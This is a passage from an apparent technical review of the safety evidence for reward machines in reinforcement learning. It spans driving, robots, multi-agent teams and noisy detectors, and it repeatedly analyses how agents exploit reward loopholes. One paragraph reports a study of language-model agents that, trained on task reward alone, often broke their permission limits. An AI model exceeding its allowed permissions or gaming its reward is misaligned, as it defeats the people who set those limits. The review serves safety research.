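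The full system's clearest advantage is in completing the exit task. It took the exit in 80.2% of ordinary episodes, compared with 50.2% for the ranked check with mappings and 42.3% for the ranked check alone. Those two almost never crashed on the exit ramp task, but they often missed the exit. (In adversarial merging, by contrast, both of them completed the merge more often than the full system did.)

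This is also the only task in the study with real stages, because the car has to enter the adjacent lane and then the off-ramp. However, the reward for these stages is added outside the reward machine. Yan and colleagues halve the machine's output and add 0.25 for each stage the car has reached. They do not say whether the other methods received the same bonuses during training. If the baselines had no reward for leaving the motorway, their training did little to encourage it.

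### What the ablation isolates

To find out which components matter, Yan and colleagues removed one at a time and repeated the adversarial two-lane test:

| Version | Training episodes without a collision | Test episodes without a collision | Average test reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 92.9% | 155.03 |
| Without the reward machine | 98.3% | 87.1% | 70.03 |
| Without the gated networks | 74.3% | 38.8% | 25.75 |
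| Without the mappings | 0% | 37.7% | −82.52 |

The reward machine accounts for 5.8 percentage points. Whether this could be chance depends on the number of test episodes, which the paper doesn't state for the adversarial tests. It gives 100 episodes per condition for the ordinary two-lane tests and ten runs of 100 for the ramps and the three-lane road. A single rate of 92.9% cannot come from 100 episodes, where every episode counts for a full percentage point, so 1,000 is more likely. For a rate *p* measured over *n* independent episodes, the 95% margin of error is about

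$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Episodes per version | Full system | Without the reward machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.9 ± 5.0 | 87.1 ± 6.6 | 5.8 ± 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 92.9 ± 1.6 | 87.1 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 2.6 |

The difference could easily be luck with 100 test episodes, but with 1,000 it is too large to come from the choice of episodes alone. These margins of error don't include variation between training runs. If the researchers trained each version only once, the version without the reward machine may just have had an unlucky run. Training each version ten times and comparing the averages would rule that out, but running more test episodes would not. The two much larger drops, of 54 and 55 points, are far outside any of these margins.

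The mappings matter so much here because one of them decides which lane a vehicle belongs to. A vehicle that forces its way in is briefly on the line between the lanes. Without the mapping, the system treats it as a vehicle in the next lane, so the gate may permit "faster" while the vehicle is entering the car's own lane. With the mapping, a vehicle near the line counts as being in both lanes. In reward machine terms, the mapping corrects the labelling function, and this correction improved safety far more than the machine's reward did. The lack of mappings does not explain every crash, however, because the version without them crashed in every training episode, while the ranked check, which also lacks them, avoided collisions in 75.5% of its training episodes.

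The gated networks reject unsafe actions and use 11 networks instead of one, and the results in the two tables roughly separate the effects of these two ideas. The ranked check with mappings, which has one network and no reward machine, drove 87.5% of its episodes without a collision. The full system without the reward machine, which has 11 networks, reached 87.1%. The extra networks therefore seem to add nothing to safety in this scenario, unless they work better with the reward machine. The loss of the check probably causes most of the drop to 38.8%.

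If removing the gated networks removes the check entirely, that 38.8% is also the best evidence that the reward helps. It would be the rate for a single network with the safe-distance reward and the mappings but no check, compared with 5.0% for the agent that had only a speed reward and a collision penalty. The improvement is large, but the car still crashes in about six out of ten drives of at most 40 seconds.

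Because this machine has no memory, memory cannot explain the gain of 5.8 points. The ablation measures the effect of making the reward depend on safe distances, and perhaps also the effect of extra inputs. The networks have 37 inputs, eight more than the 29 numbers that describe the driving situation, and those eight could be four safe-distance results and four machine states. A test of memory would need a traffic rule that depends on the past, such as a stop sign, and a baseline with the same reward and observations but no record of the stop.

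### Stop lines and lane discipline

*Traffic Rule Compliant AVs using end-to-end RL* presents a reward machine that requires the car to stop at a line before it drives on and to keep a safe distance throughout. According to the project page, the trained cars obeyed the rules in every tested scenario and had no collisions. The tests took place in highway-env, a much simpler simulator than CARLA.

The page reports success on the right kind of task, but with too little detail for anyone to evaluate the claim. It does not give the number of scenarios. The true failure rate could be as high as 14% after 20 successes in a row, but at most 0.3% after 1,000. The page also leaves the definitions of the machine's labels to a forthcoming manuscript, so readers can't check whether "stopped" means a speed of zero or something closer to Tesla's rolling stop. It includes training curves for its method and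 some baselines, but without the label definitions, readers can't tell whether those baselines had access to any information showing that the car had stopped.

The project's next step is to simulate a junction without traffic lights, where cars go in order of arrival. The other simulated cars also follow this order, which makes the scenario a better test of priority rules than the empty streets used by Xu and colleagues. But it won't show what the trained car does when another driver goes out of turn.

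*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* also uses highway-env, for a car that should drive fast, avoid collisions and prefer the right-hand lane. These goals conflict when the right-hand lane is full of slow traffic. One event in the reward machine is spending ten steps in a row outside the right-hand lane. The researchers trained agents with different rewards and penalties and tested each on 100 episodes after every 100,000 training steps. Lowering the machine's value for staying out of the right-hand lane made the agents satisfy the right-lane requirement more often.

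This shows that the designer can adjust the car's behaviour by changing one number in the machine. It is weaker evidence of good lane discipline, because the car only has to stay in the right-hand lane for one stretch of 15 steps in a 100-step episode. A car that spends the first 80 steps in the left-hand lane and the rest in the right-hand lane passes. The paper plots the results but does not tabulate collision rates for the driving task, and it compares different settings of the same machine rather than agents with and without one.

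The same paper explains why the researchers do not use the robustness score of the whole requirement as a reward at every step. Early in an episode, the score for a 100-step formula depends mostly on what has yet to happen, so it gives the agent little information about its latest action. The machine uses short formulas during training, and the researchers keep the long ones for evaluating complete episodes. They suggest adding a shield in future work, such as one that forbids acceleration whenever another car is dangerously close.

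### Traffic rules without reward machines

Other researchers have taught cars traffic rules without reward machines, and for some rules their methods are simpler. At a red light, the car has to stop because the light is red now, so the reward needs no memory. The hard part is writing a reward that makes the car stop in the right place.

In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the researchers first penalized the car if it failed to brake or stop within a fixed distance of a red light or pedestrian crossing. The car stopped too early when this distance was large, but when it was smaller, the car learned to break the rule while avoiding the penalty. A reward machine with the same threshold in its labelling function would have had the same problem.

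Their solution was a *virtual leader*, an imaginary vehicle that the agent has to follow safely. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) uses the same idea. When the light turns red, the system places a stationary virtual vehicle of zero length at the stop line, and removes it when the light turns green. The reward for following other vehicles safely also makes the car stop at the light, so the designer does not need a separate reward for braking. The penalty no longer uses one fixed threshold, because the right moment to brake depends on the car's speed and its distance to the line.

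A virtual vehicle alone would not be enough for a stop sign. It would have to stay until the car had stopped and then disappear, which requires the same yes-or-no memory as the first reward machine for the stop line. The two methods combine well, since a virtual vehicle can guide the car's braking while a reward machine tracks whether the car has stopped.

A reward can also handle exceptions without memory. The rulebook of Bogdoll and colleagues, for example, lowers the penalty for leaving the lane when an obstacle blocks it. They report how well the car follows each rule on a scale from 0 for a violation to 1 for full compliance. A car that crosses a solid line to get around an obstacle scores badly on the lane rule, even if the law permits the manoeuvre, so readers have to consider the lane score together with the situation on the road to tell whether the car drove lawfully. The output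 of the reward machine with a "passing" state already distinguishes lawful from unlawful driving.

*TrafficSignBench* (2026) measures whether cars obey traffic signs, which tests that check only for collisions mostly miss. It has automatic checks for 34 signs and 29,000 test scenarios on real road layouts. Its main score counts a test as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Standard driving systems succeeded in only 2.9 to 9.0% of the tests. Further training on an expert's driving raised one of them, PlanT-2, from 5.9% to 72.3% without any reward machine. The best expert, which had information the other systems lacked, reached 80.0%.

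After this training, PlanT-2 disobeyed the sign in only 3.4% of episodes. In another 24.7%, it obeyed the sign but missed its destination, like the cars in CARLA that drove safely past their motorway exit. When the researchers hid which sign was present, the success rate fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the car was responding to the signs and not just driving more cautiously. A similar test would be useful for reward machines, with the machine state hidden from a trained car. If the car still obeyed the stop sign just as often, the memory would not explain its obedience.

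## Safety evidence outside driving

Most reward-machine papers report how often an agent completes its task and how quickly it learns, but not how often it breaks a rule or causes harm. Goodall and Belardinelli, whose shield uses a similar automaton, also describe this literature as mainly about specifying tasks. Task success is evidence of safety only if the machine withholds the reward from an agent that did damage along the way, and then only for the kinds of damage the designer wrote into the machine.

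### Breaking decorations in the office

In the coffee task from the office grid of Toro Icarte and colleagues, breaking a decoration ends the episode without reward. The machine has no negative rewards. The agent avoids decorations only because, if it breaks one, it loses the chance to earn a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee.

This is enough to make the optimal policy break nothing if a clear route exists and every move succeeds. On a slippery floor, discounting can favour a risky shortcut, as it did on the icy road. If the safe route takes 14 steps longer, the study's discount factor of 0.9 multiplies the value of the delivery by 0.9¹⁴ = 0.23, so the best policy takes the short route past a decoration unless the risk of breaking it is above 77%. If the agent can no longer deliver the coffee, breaking a decoration does not reduce its expected reward.

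The machine also protects only what the designer's propositions refer to. If somebody leaves a laptop on the floor and no proposition refers to it, the label and the reward are the same whether the agent steps on the laptop or walks around it. If the shortest route leads over the laptop, the agent will take it.

The same researchers' bouncing-ball environment has ten tasks, such as touching a red ball and then a green one. In eight tasks, touching a ball of the wrong colour has no effect on the reward. In the other two, the agent fails if it touches any colour except the next one in the sequence. The collision is physically identical in both cases, and it counts as a mistake only where the designer has forbidden it. Reward machines thus offer a way to enforce prohibitions but not to discover which ones are needed.

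### Three questions to ask of a study

Three questions help to decide what a result says about safety:

1. Was there a baseline with the same memory but no machine? If not, a simple flag might explain the whole improvement.
2. Did the researchers count violations during training? A test of the finished agent leaves out whatever it broke while it was learning.
3. Was the labelling function perfect? A simulator knows exactly where everything is, whereas a robot has to work it out from its sensors.

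In the office grid, the cross-product baseline had the same memory as the reward-machine agent, and the labels came straight from the agent's position. The published curves do not count broken decorations, but exploration must have caused some breakage even late in training. The agent moved at random in 10% of steps, with four directions to choose from, so an agent next to a decoration would step on it by chance 2.5% of the time.

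*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how far an agent exceeds its safety limit over the whole of training, because two algorithms can end with the same reward and safety cost even if one exceeded the limit by much more along the way. Suppose two office robots both learn to break no more than one decoration in 100 episodes. If one broke 50 during training and the other broke 3,000, they would look equally safe in a test after training.

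### Walking robots

DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, used reward machines to teach a four-legged robot six gaits and ran the result on real hardware. The machines use four propositions to track which feet are touching the ground. The machine for a trot has two states. It moves from the first to the second when only the front-right and back-left feet are in the air, and back when only the other two are.

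Whenever the reward machine changes state, the robot's ordinary walking reward for that time step is multiplied by 1,000. The robot could collect this bonus more often by moving its feet as fast as possible, so each gait has a minimum number of time steps between state changes. The controller runs at 50 time steps per second, so a minimum of six time steps is 0.12 seconds.

The researchers trained each gait with five random seeds and compared the full method with three versions that lacked the machine state. One received the current foot contacts instead, and another received the foot contacts and the last 12 steps of history. The full method earned reward faster for all six gaits, with the largest gap for the most complicated gait. The version with history did no better than the other two.

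None of the three baselines had the same memory as the full method. At the slowest setting for most gaits, the machine must wait at least 12 steps (0.24 seconds) between state changes, so the last important pose may already have dropped out of the record. A fairer baseline for the trot would have had a flag for which pair of feet was last in the air, but that would have made it the same agent as the full method, which is ordinary PPO with the machine state as an extra input and no counterfactual experience. The experiment therefore shows that a compact memory helps a robot learn a gait, but it gives no evidence that a reward machine is better than a hand-made flag.

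DeFazio and colleagues did count one kind of harm, which was falls. After training, they ran every policy in simulation for 20,000 seconds on each type of terrain. No gait fell on flat ground. The slow gait called "walk" had the fewest falls on every other terrain except a gentle downhill slope, so they describe it as the most stable there. However, its commanded speed was only half that of the other gaits. If the robots kept to the middle of their speed ranges, a walking robot covered 7.5 km in that time and the others covered 15 km, which changes the ranking:

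| Gait | Falls, steep uphill | Falls per km | Falls, steep downhill | Falls per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.73 | 0.36 | 4.54 | 0.61 |
| Pace | 3.09 | 0.21 | 5.02 | 0.33 |
| Trot | 5.51 | 0.37 | 6.35 | 0.42 |
| Half-bound | 7.87 | 0.52 | 6.76 | 0.45 |

For a robot that has to get somewhere, pace looks safer than walk on both slopes. These figures can't show whether reward machines reduce falls, because all the gaits compared were trained with them and the test did not include the versions without the machine state. Falling is not part of the reward machine. The simulator ends a training episode when anything other than a foot touches the ground, much as a broken decoration ends an episode in the office.

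All six policies then ran without further training on a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, on an outdoor concrete path. The feet touched the ground in the intended order while a person steered by joystick. This is good evidence that a reward machine's labels can come from real sensors, here force sensors in the feet. The evidence about safety is weak because concrete is an easy surface and the paper does not report the number of outdoor trials or any falls. It also does not report how often the sensors gave a wrong label.

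In more recent work on gaits, *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Bakirci and colleagues, 2026) uses signal temporal logic to specify both how the legs should synchronise and which safety bounds the robot should respect. It shapes the reward with these formulas and does not use a reward machine.

### Robot arms

In *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (2020), Camacho, Varley and colleagues gave a robot arm the task of putting three coloured blocks on their plates inside a container. The arm learns from images. Fifteen yes-or-no features record whether each block is on the table, in the gripper or in some part of the container. Each combination of their values that occurs in a set of demonstrations becomes a state of the reward machine.

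The machine has no memory in the sense of the earlier test, because the present features alone determine its next state. The paper describes the task as Markovian. It tests whether the agent learns better when told which stage it has reached, even though the image already contains that information. The design separates two possible benefits well by comparing a standard deep Q-network with one that gets only the shaped reward, one that gets only the machine state, and one that gets both. Each addition helped on its own, and both together helped much more, while the standard network failed to learn good policies even for very simple tasks.

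These are gains in learning speed and in the quality of the finished policy. As in the office example, their relevance to safety depends on what the features cover. If the arm knocks a block off its plate, the features change, the machine returns to an earlier stage and the arm loses shaping reward. But if the arm cracks the block while putting it down in the right place, no feature changes and the arm gets full reward.

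In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) learn both the reward machine and the events that drive it from visual demonstrations, so the designer doesn't have to specify any propositions in advance. They report that the resulting machines capture the structure of the tasks and that agents can learn optimal policies from them. This saves a lot of work for staged goals, but it seems a poor way to learn prohibitions. If nobody knocks over a glass in the demonstrations, the data contain no example from which to learn a penalty for it.

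### Teams of agents

A team can share one reward machine that describes the whole task, but training the team as a single agent soon becomes impractical because the number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead splits the team's machine into one small machine per agent. In the paper's grid, a central policy for three agents would have needed about two billion stored values.

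In the main example, agent 1 has to reach a goal behind a red barrier. It first presses a yellow button, which lets agent 2 through to a green button. The green button lets agent 3 through, and agents 2 and 3 then have to stand on a red button together to open the barrier. An algorithm derives each agent's machine by deleting every event that the agent does not need to know about and merging the states that those events connected. Agent 1's machine becomes "press yellow, wait until the red button is down, go to the goal".

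A careless split can lose part of the task. If the yellow button were missing from agent 1's list of events, agent 1's machine would no longer require pressing it, and the team would be stuck. A program can check for this by recombining the individual machines and comparing the result with the original. If the two are equivalent, the team has completed its task exactly when every agent has completed its part. This guarantee also requires that the labelling function split into one part per agent, and that agents sharing an event confirm it with each other before their machines move on.

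The guarantee is about what counts as success. It does not say that the agents will succeed. For that, Neary and colleagues give bounds. Let *V*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that agent *i* completes its part when the whole team acts together, and *V* the probability that the team completes the task. Then

$$\max\{0,\ V_1 + \dots + V_N - (N-1)\}\ \le\ V\ \le\ \min\{V_1, \dots, V_N\}$$

With three agents that each succeed 95% of the time, the team succeeds between 85% and 95% of the time. With ten such agents, the lower bound falls to 50%, and each agent would need a 99.9% success rate to guarantee 99% for the team. An engineer cannot take these probabilities directly from training, because each agent trains alone. Whenever an agent needs a teammate's confirmation, the software supplies one with probability 0.3 at each step, so the confirmation eventually arrives in training, but a real teammate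 might never give it.

The experiments compared this method with independent learners and hierarchical learners, in ten runs per task. Both baselines had extra memory, for example of which buttons the team had already pressed. When two agents had to meet and then go to separate goals, the hierarchical learners did slightly better than the new method. With ten agents, neither baseline learned to complete the task in the time allowed. In the button task, the new method's policy finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical learners' policy.

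All of these results are numbers of steps to completion. The study doesn't measure harm, and its model leaves out collisions, the most obvious kind. Each agent's movement depends only on its own position and action, so two agents can pass through each other. The reward machines coordinate only the order of events. To keep warehouse robots apart, a designer would have to add "two robots are too close" as an event, and each robot would need to know where the others are, which the split is meant to make unnecessary.

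*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) arranges reward machines in a hierarchy, in which higher-level policies choose subtasks and the lowest-level policies control all the agents' actions. Earlier methods assume that agents depend on each other only weakly, because each agent's reward machine has to be small for efficient learning. The hierarchy could suit closely coupled work, such as two robots carrying a pane of glass, where poor coordination does the most damage.

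### Studies that count violations

The recent studies that come closest to testing the safety of reward machines use other methods. One, by Goodall and Belardinelli, uses a shield. They contrast it with Automata Constrained Q-learning, which uses shaping and penalties to make the optimal policy safe but, like a reward machine with penalties, gives no explicit guarantee before learning has converged. They also point out that counterfactual experience, which speeds up learning with reward machines, would work in their own system, so it could speed up learning with a shield too. However, even their Pac-Man figures count violations only in the last 100 episodes of training.

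For drones, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the violation rate throughout training. A small Crazyflie drone has to hover at a target that moves every five seconds, while some obstacles drift at random and others fly straight at it. The baseline is PPO with penalties for entering the safety margin around an obstacle or the edge of the arena, for being within half a second of entering it, and for crashing. Training with these penalties led to a higher return but less safety, and larger penalties made training unstable. The paper's method, which has no penalty to tune, earned a comparable return and kept violations low throughout.

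Neither drone agent had a reward machine. The baseline is still informative, because these penalties depend only on the present situation, assuming that the half-second prediction does too. A one-state reward machine could issue the same penalties, so writing them as a machine would not have made the drone any safer. (More careful tuning might have, as the paper concedes.)

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tests rule-following in agents built on language models. The agents get tasks with limits on what they may use, and a program checks each attempt for violations. Some agents were trained on task reward alone, and others on the same reward minus a penalty for violations. The program does the job of a labelling function, although there is no reward machine here either.

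| Agent | Completed the task safely under restricted permission |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 72.9% |
| Trained on task reward only | 25.0% |
| Trained with the penalty | 91.7% |

These percentages correspond to 35, 12 and 44 out of 48 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the improvement from 72.9% to 91.7% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so it is probably real but could be small. The drop to 25.0% is far too large to be due to chance. It happened even though the agents had been told the rules, so a reward machine with edges for progress and none for violations could lead to a similar drop.

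Agents trained with the penalty still acted when they had permission. In one pair of tests, such an agent made 9 external requests under the narrower permission and 17 under the wider one, and its score for useful work rose from 0.708 to 1.000. It committed no violations in either test. A similar pair of tests would suit a reward machine for staged permissions, such as "ask for approval, then send the payment". Researchers could run the agent once with approval and once without, and count how often it sends the payment in each case.

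## Errors in detection and in the machine itself

Most of the experiments so far used perfect labels from a simulator, but a real car's detectors will sometimes be wrong about whether it is standing still. With a Markovian reward, a wrong label affects the reward for a single step. With a reward machine, it can also change the machine's state and so affect later rewards. For example, one false "still" in the last metre before the line moves the stop-sign machine to "stopped", where it stays until the car crosses.

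Take a car that creeps through the last metre at 0.5 m/s. This takes two seconds, or 40 frames at 20 frames per second. If the detector wrongly reports "still" in 0.1% of frames, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false stop is

$$1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 0.039$$

A detector that is right in 99.9% of frames therefore records a stop that never happened in about one approach out of 25.

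Real errors often come in runs, because glare or a faulty sensor lasts for more than one frame. If every run covered a whole approach, the same 0.1% of bad frames would spoil only 0.1% of approaches. The error rate per frame alone is therefore not enough to work out how often the machine goes wrong.

Missed detections matter most for brief events. A car that comes to a full stop stays still for many frames, so a detector that misses the stop in one frame will probably catch it in the next. But the car crosses the line in a single step. If the detector misses that step, a car that failed to stop has no violation recorded, and a car that stopped lawfully never reaches "crossed legally" and gets no reward at its destination.

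In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured how quickly such errors add up. In their grid game, an agent has to visit six coloured shapes, first the red ones, then the blue, then the green. They flipped each of the five propositions with a fixed probability. A flip rate of 0.5% put the machine in the wrong state in 15% of episodes, and a rate of 5% did so in 75%. The formula above gives roughly these figures if each episode has about 30 chances for a harmful flip.

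### Errors in training and errors in use

If the detector makes mistakes during training, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour. Rare, random mistakes do little harm. If the detector falsely reports a stop in 3.9% of approaches, rolling through the stop sign is worth about −9.4 on average at the line instead of −10, so stopping is still much better.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If a camera-based detector reported "still" whenever fresh snow hid the texture of the road, the agent would learn that it could cross snowy junctions without stopping and collect its +10 anyway. More training would make it better at this, because it learns whatever earns the most reward.

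Detection errors during use can mislead even an agent that has learned the right policy. In the "stopped" state, the right action is to accelerate, so if the detector falsely reports a stop while the car is still braking, the policy will accelerate across the line. With 40 moving frames in the last metre of each approach, a car that meets ten stop signs a day would run nearly three a week.

Training in a simulator with perfect labels prevents detection errors during training but leaves the agent unprepared for a detector that makes mistakes. A designer can instead calculate the reward from the true labels and give the agent only what its own sensors detect. The agent then learns how much to rely on its detector.

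The simplest protection is to have the machine move to "stopped" only after three "still" frames in a row, which takes two extra states. Independent errors at the rate above then cause a false stop in only about 4 of every 100 million approaches. This doesn't help against snow, which causes detection errors for many frames in a row.

### A probability for each machine state

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, train agents with true rewards and unreliable detectors. They compare three ways to track the machine state:

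- *Naive* tracking accepts the detector's best guess and moves the machine accordingly.
- *Independent belief updating* (IBU) keeps a probability for every machine state and updates it with the detector's probability for each possible label.
- *Temporal dependency modelling* (TDM) trains a neural network to estimate the probabilities of the machine states directly from everything the agent has observed.

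If *b*<sub>t</sub>(*u*) is the probability of machine state *u* after step *t*, and *P*<sub>t</sub>(σ) is the detector's probability for label σ, the IBU update is

$$b_t(u') = \sum_{u,\sigma\,:\,\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'} b_{t-1}(u)\,P_t(\sigma)$$

Suppose the detector gives "approach and still" a probability of 30% in one frame. Naive tracking rounds this down to "no stop". Independent belief updating (IBU) assigns 30% to "stopped" and 70% to "not yet stopped", and a policy that receives both numbers can keep braking.

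IBU goes wrong when it counts the same evidence repeatedly. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that digs for gold but can't tell gold from worthless pyrite. If it digs at a spot that has a 30% chance of containing gold, IBU calculates a 30% chance that the robot now has gold. After a second dig at the same spot, the figure rises to 51%, and after ten it is 97%. The true probability is still 30%, because digging again doesn't change whether the spot contained gold.

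IBU also cannot correct a mistake. If the agent later sees proof that there was never any gold, the probability of "has gold" doesn't fall, because the machine has no edge back to the earlier state. The stop-sign machine has the same problem, since no edge leads from "stopped" back to "not yet stopped".

The three methods led to very different behaviour:

| Task | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
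| Bring gold to a depot | Digs up pyrite at a spot it rates 60% likely to be gold, then leaves | Digs repeatedly at the same spots | Digs at several spots |
| Fetch a package past a traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Clean a kitchen, then leave | Cleans it | Wanders around outside | Cleans it |

In the traffic-light task, the agent's only camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive tracker always records that the agent has not run a red light. An agent that has run one still receives a penalty, but only when it gets home.

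In the kitchen task, each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the agent can't check from outside the kitchen. IBU treats every step spent outside as a new one-in-three chance that each chore is done. After ten steps, it gives each chore a 98% probability of being done, so the agent has little reason to go in.

TDM nearly matched an agent with perfect labels in every task, while an agent with a neural memory but no reward machine made little progress. But TDM needs training data that include the true machine state. For each of their three larger tasks, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 episodes from an agent that acted at random. Such an agent would rarely stop within a metre of a stop line, so a driving version would need far more data or deliberately chosen examples. The network also works for only one machine, so it must be retrained if the rule changes.

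In a fourth task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour. The detectors were least reliable near the distance at which a pillar counted as "reached", so the trained agents drove closer. A car could similarly learn to make its stops unmistakable.

### Using what is known about the errors

Parac and Ardon's belief update includes two further kinds of knowledge. It uses each detector's rates of false alarms and missed detections, and it uses a *prior*, which describes the combinations of labels that can occur. In the grid game, every object has both a colour and a shape. If the detectors report "red" but no shape, and the task is to reach a red object, the update still puts 94% on "not reached". If they report "red" and "circle" together, it puts 84% on "reached". (This example assumes that the detectors catch 90% of true cases and raise false alarms in 5% of the others.)

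The table shows success rates, averaged over five training runs, when the researchers flipped labels during both training and testing. One task is to visit all six shapes in colour order, and the other is to visit three colours in order while avoiding triangles.

| Task | Labels flipped | Naive | IBU | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six shapes | 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| | 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
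| | 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% |
| Avoid triangles | 0.5% | 82% | 80% | 90% |
| | 2% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| | 5% | 42% | 59% | 79% |

IBU's collapse in the first task shows that keeping probabilities isn't always safer than guessing. Parac and Ardon attribute the collapse to the lack of a prior, which leaves the probability spread over too many machine states. The full update also failed in the first task when the researchers set its assumed error rate to 10% instead of the true 5%, with success falling from 52% to zero. Assuming half the true rate did no harm.

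Even with the full update, the agent failed about one episode in five in the first task when the error rate was 2%. The errors were all independent, so the test doesn't show how well the update works when errors come in runs. The error rate was also the same in training and in use, which makes it impossible to tell whether errors in training or errors in use did more damage.

### Learning the machine from unreliable labels

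JIRP, which learned a reward machine for junctions, revises its guess whenever an episode contradicts it. With unreliable labels, this would make it build a machine around every sensor error. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, instead allow the machine to leave some episodes unexplained. Their method, Prob-IRM, works as follows:

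1. The detector gives a probability for each proposition at each step. A coffee sensor that is 99% accurate may sound reliable, but if only 2 of 108 locations have coffee, an alarm means coffee only 65% of the time.
2. From each episode, the program draws ten possible label sequences according to these probabilities.
3. A program that learns logical rules looks for a small machine that explains most of the sequences. Each unexplained sequence adds a penalty, which is larger for sequences that come up often.
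4. The agent trains with the probabilities of the machine states as an input, which it calculates with IBU.
5. After each episode, the program checks how much probability the machine gave to the actual outcome (success, failure or neither). If the machine does badly over many episodes, the program looks for a better one.

The last step, detecting a wrong machine, depends on the assumption that the agent always knows for certain how an episode ended. Parac and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information. For the stop sign, somebody would have to watch the training drives and record whether the car had stopped. This is feasible during training but not for every journey afterwards.

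*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) introduced an earlier version that used tables and worked only in environments with a finite number of states. The 2026 version uses neural networks, and the researchers tested it on three office-grid tasks and three with bouncing coloured balls. In the main tests, usually only the sensor for the first event in the task was unreliable, with a confidence of 80% or 90%. Prob-IRM reached about the same final reward as an agent with a handwritten machine, except in the hardest office task at 80%, where it fell short on one set of maps. A similar method that treats its labels as correct did much worse when they were unreliable.

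With sensors at 80%, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did somewhat worse with four, and mostly failed with five. Longer sequences produce fewer error-free episodes, and the program needs some of those to find the right machine.

In one test with several unreliable sensors, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. The handwritten machine had an edge directly from the start to the finish, for the case in which coffee and office appear in the same step. False alarms moved a little probability along this edge at every step, until episodes ended too early. In the machine that Prob-IRM learned, probability reached the finish more slowly. A machine that is correct for perfect labels may therefore work poorly with unreliable ones, and designers should check any edge that skips a stage.

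Parac and colleagues also describe an error that better sensors would not fix. If the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, the simplest reward machine that fits every episode is "go to the office", which leaves out the coffee. Similarly, if traffic forces the car to stop at every junction in the training data, a learned machine could leave out the stop, and nobody would notice until the car reached an empty junction.

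### Other sources of machines

A machine can also be derived from an expert's behaviour, randomly varying rewards or a written description, or found by searching for it and the detector together.

| Source | Main assumption | Sign of a wrong machine |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's behaviour | The expert does the task well | It predicts actions that the expert doesn't take |
| Rewards that vary at random | There is enough data to average them | Its average rewards differ from the real ones |
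| Joint search with the detector | The observed rewards are right | New episodes contradict it |
| A written description | The description is complete | Somebody reads it, or compares it with an expert's machine |

An expert's driving doesn't fully determine the reward. A driver who always stops at stop signs would behave the same way whether the penalty for running one was 10 or 1,000. So the designer can't learn from the recordings how much risk the driver would accept on an icy road, unless they include icy roads. And if the expert habitually rolls through empty junctions, the learned machine will reward that.

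Random rewards are a problem for methods like JIRP because a reward of 0.9 looks like a contradiction when the machine predicts 1. Parac and colleagues cite Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022), who learn machines with random rewards, and Dohmen and colleagues (2022), who learn machines that change state at random. In both cases, a single surprising episode doesn't prove the machine wrong, so mistakes take longer to discover.

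Verginis and colleagues (2024) learn the machine while also improving the detector. According to Parac and colleagues, the method keeps two versions of the detector, one that supplies the labels for learning the machine and another that reflects the latest evidence. When the two differ too much, learning starts again. The method relies on repeated visits to the same states, so it is hard to use where positions and speeds vary continuously. Umili and colleagues (2023) adapt reward machines to images by turning the machine into a probabilistic automaton.

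When a program learns both the detector and the reward machine from rewards alone, their errors can cancel out. Suppose the task is to touch a red ball and then a green one. A machine for "green, then red" gives the same rewards if the detector swaps the two colours. No amount of reward data would reveal the mix-up, and a person who read the machine would misunderstand the task.

Parac and Ardon use a language model to turn a sentence in plain English into a list of the propositions that the task needs and a reward machine. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then serves as the labelling function. Both models are Gemma 4, which Google has made openly available. The language model attempted each of 12 tasks ten times, and 114 of the 120 machines were equivalent to an expert's. The other six were malformed in ways that a program can detect, such as having two edges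 from one state that apply to the same label.

When the model also received the expert's propositions and wrote a separate machine for each independent part of the task, all 120 machines were correct. When it had to write one machine for the whole task, 87 were correct. These tasks were clearly worded, as in "Open both the drawer and the window." A phrase like "safe distance" would have been a harder test, because it has no single expert machine to compare the result with.

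The agents themselves trained with the experts' machines, so their results show only how well the image labels worked. For a simulated robot arm, the success rates were:

| Task | Naive | IBU | Full update | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close and lock both | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

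The comparison slightly favors the full update, which used machines with extra states for conditions such as "unlocked". The learning algorithm also matters, since a different one reached 92% on the closing and locking task with the same image labels. Splitting the task into propositions still clearly helped. When the vision-language model judged from images whether the whole task was complete, agents reached 73% on the first task and less than 10% on the other three.

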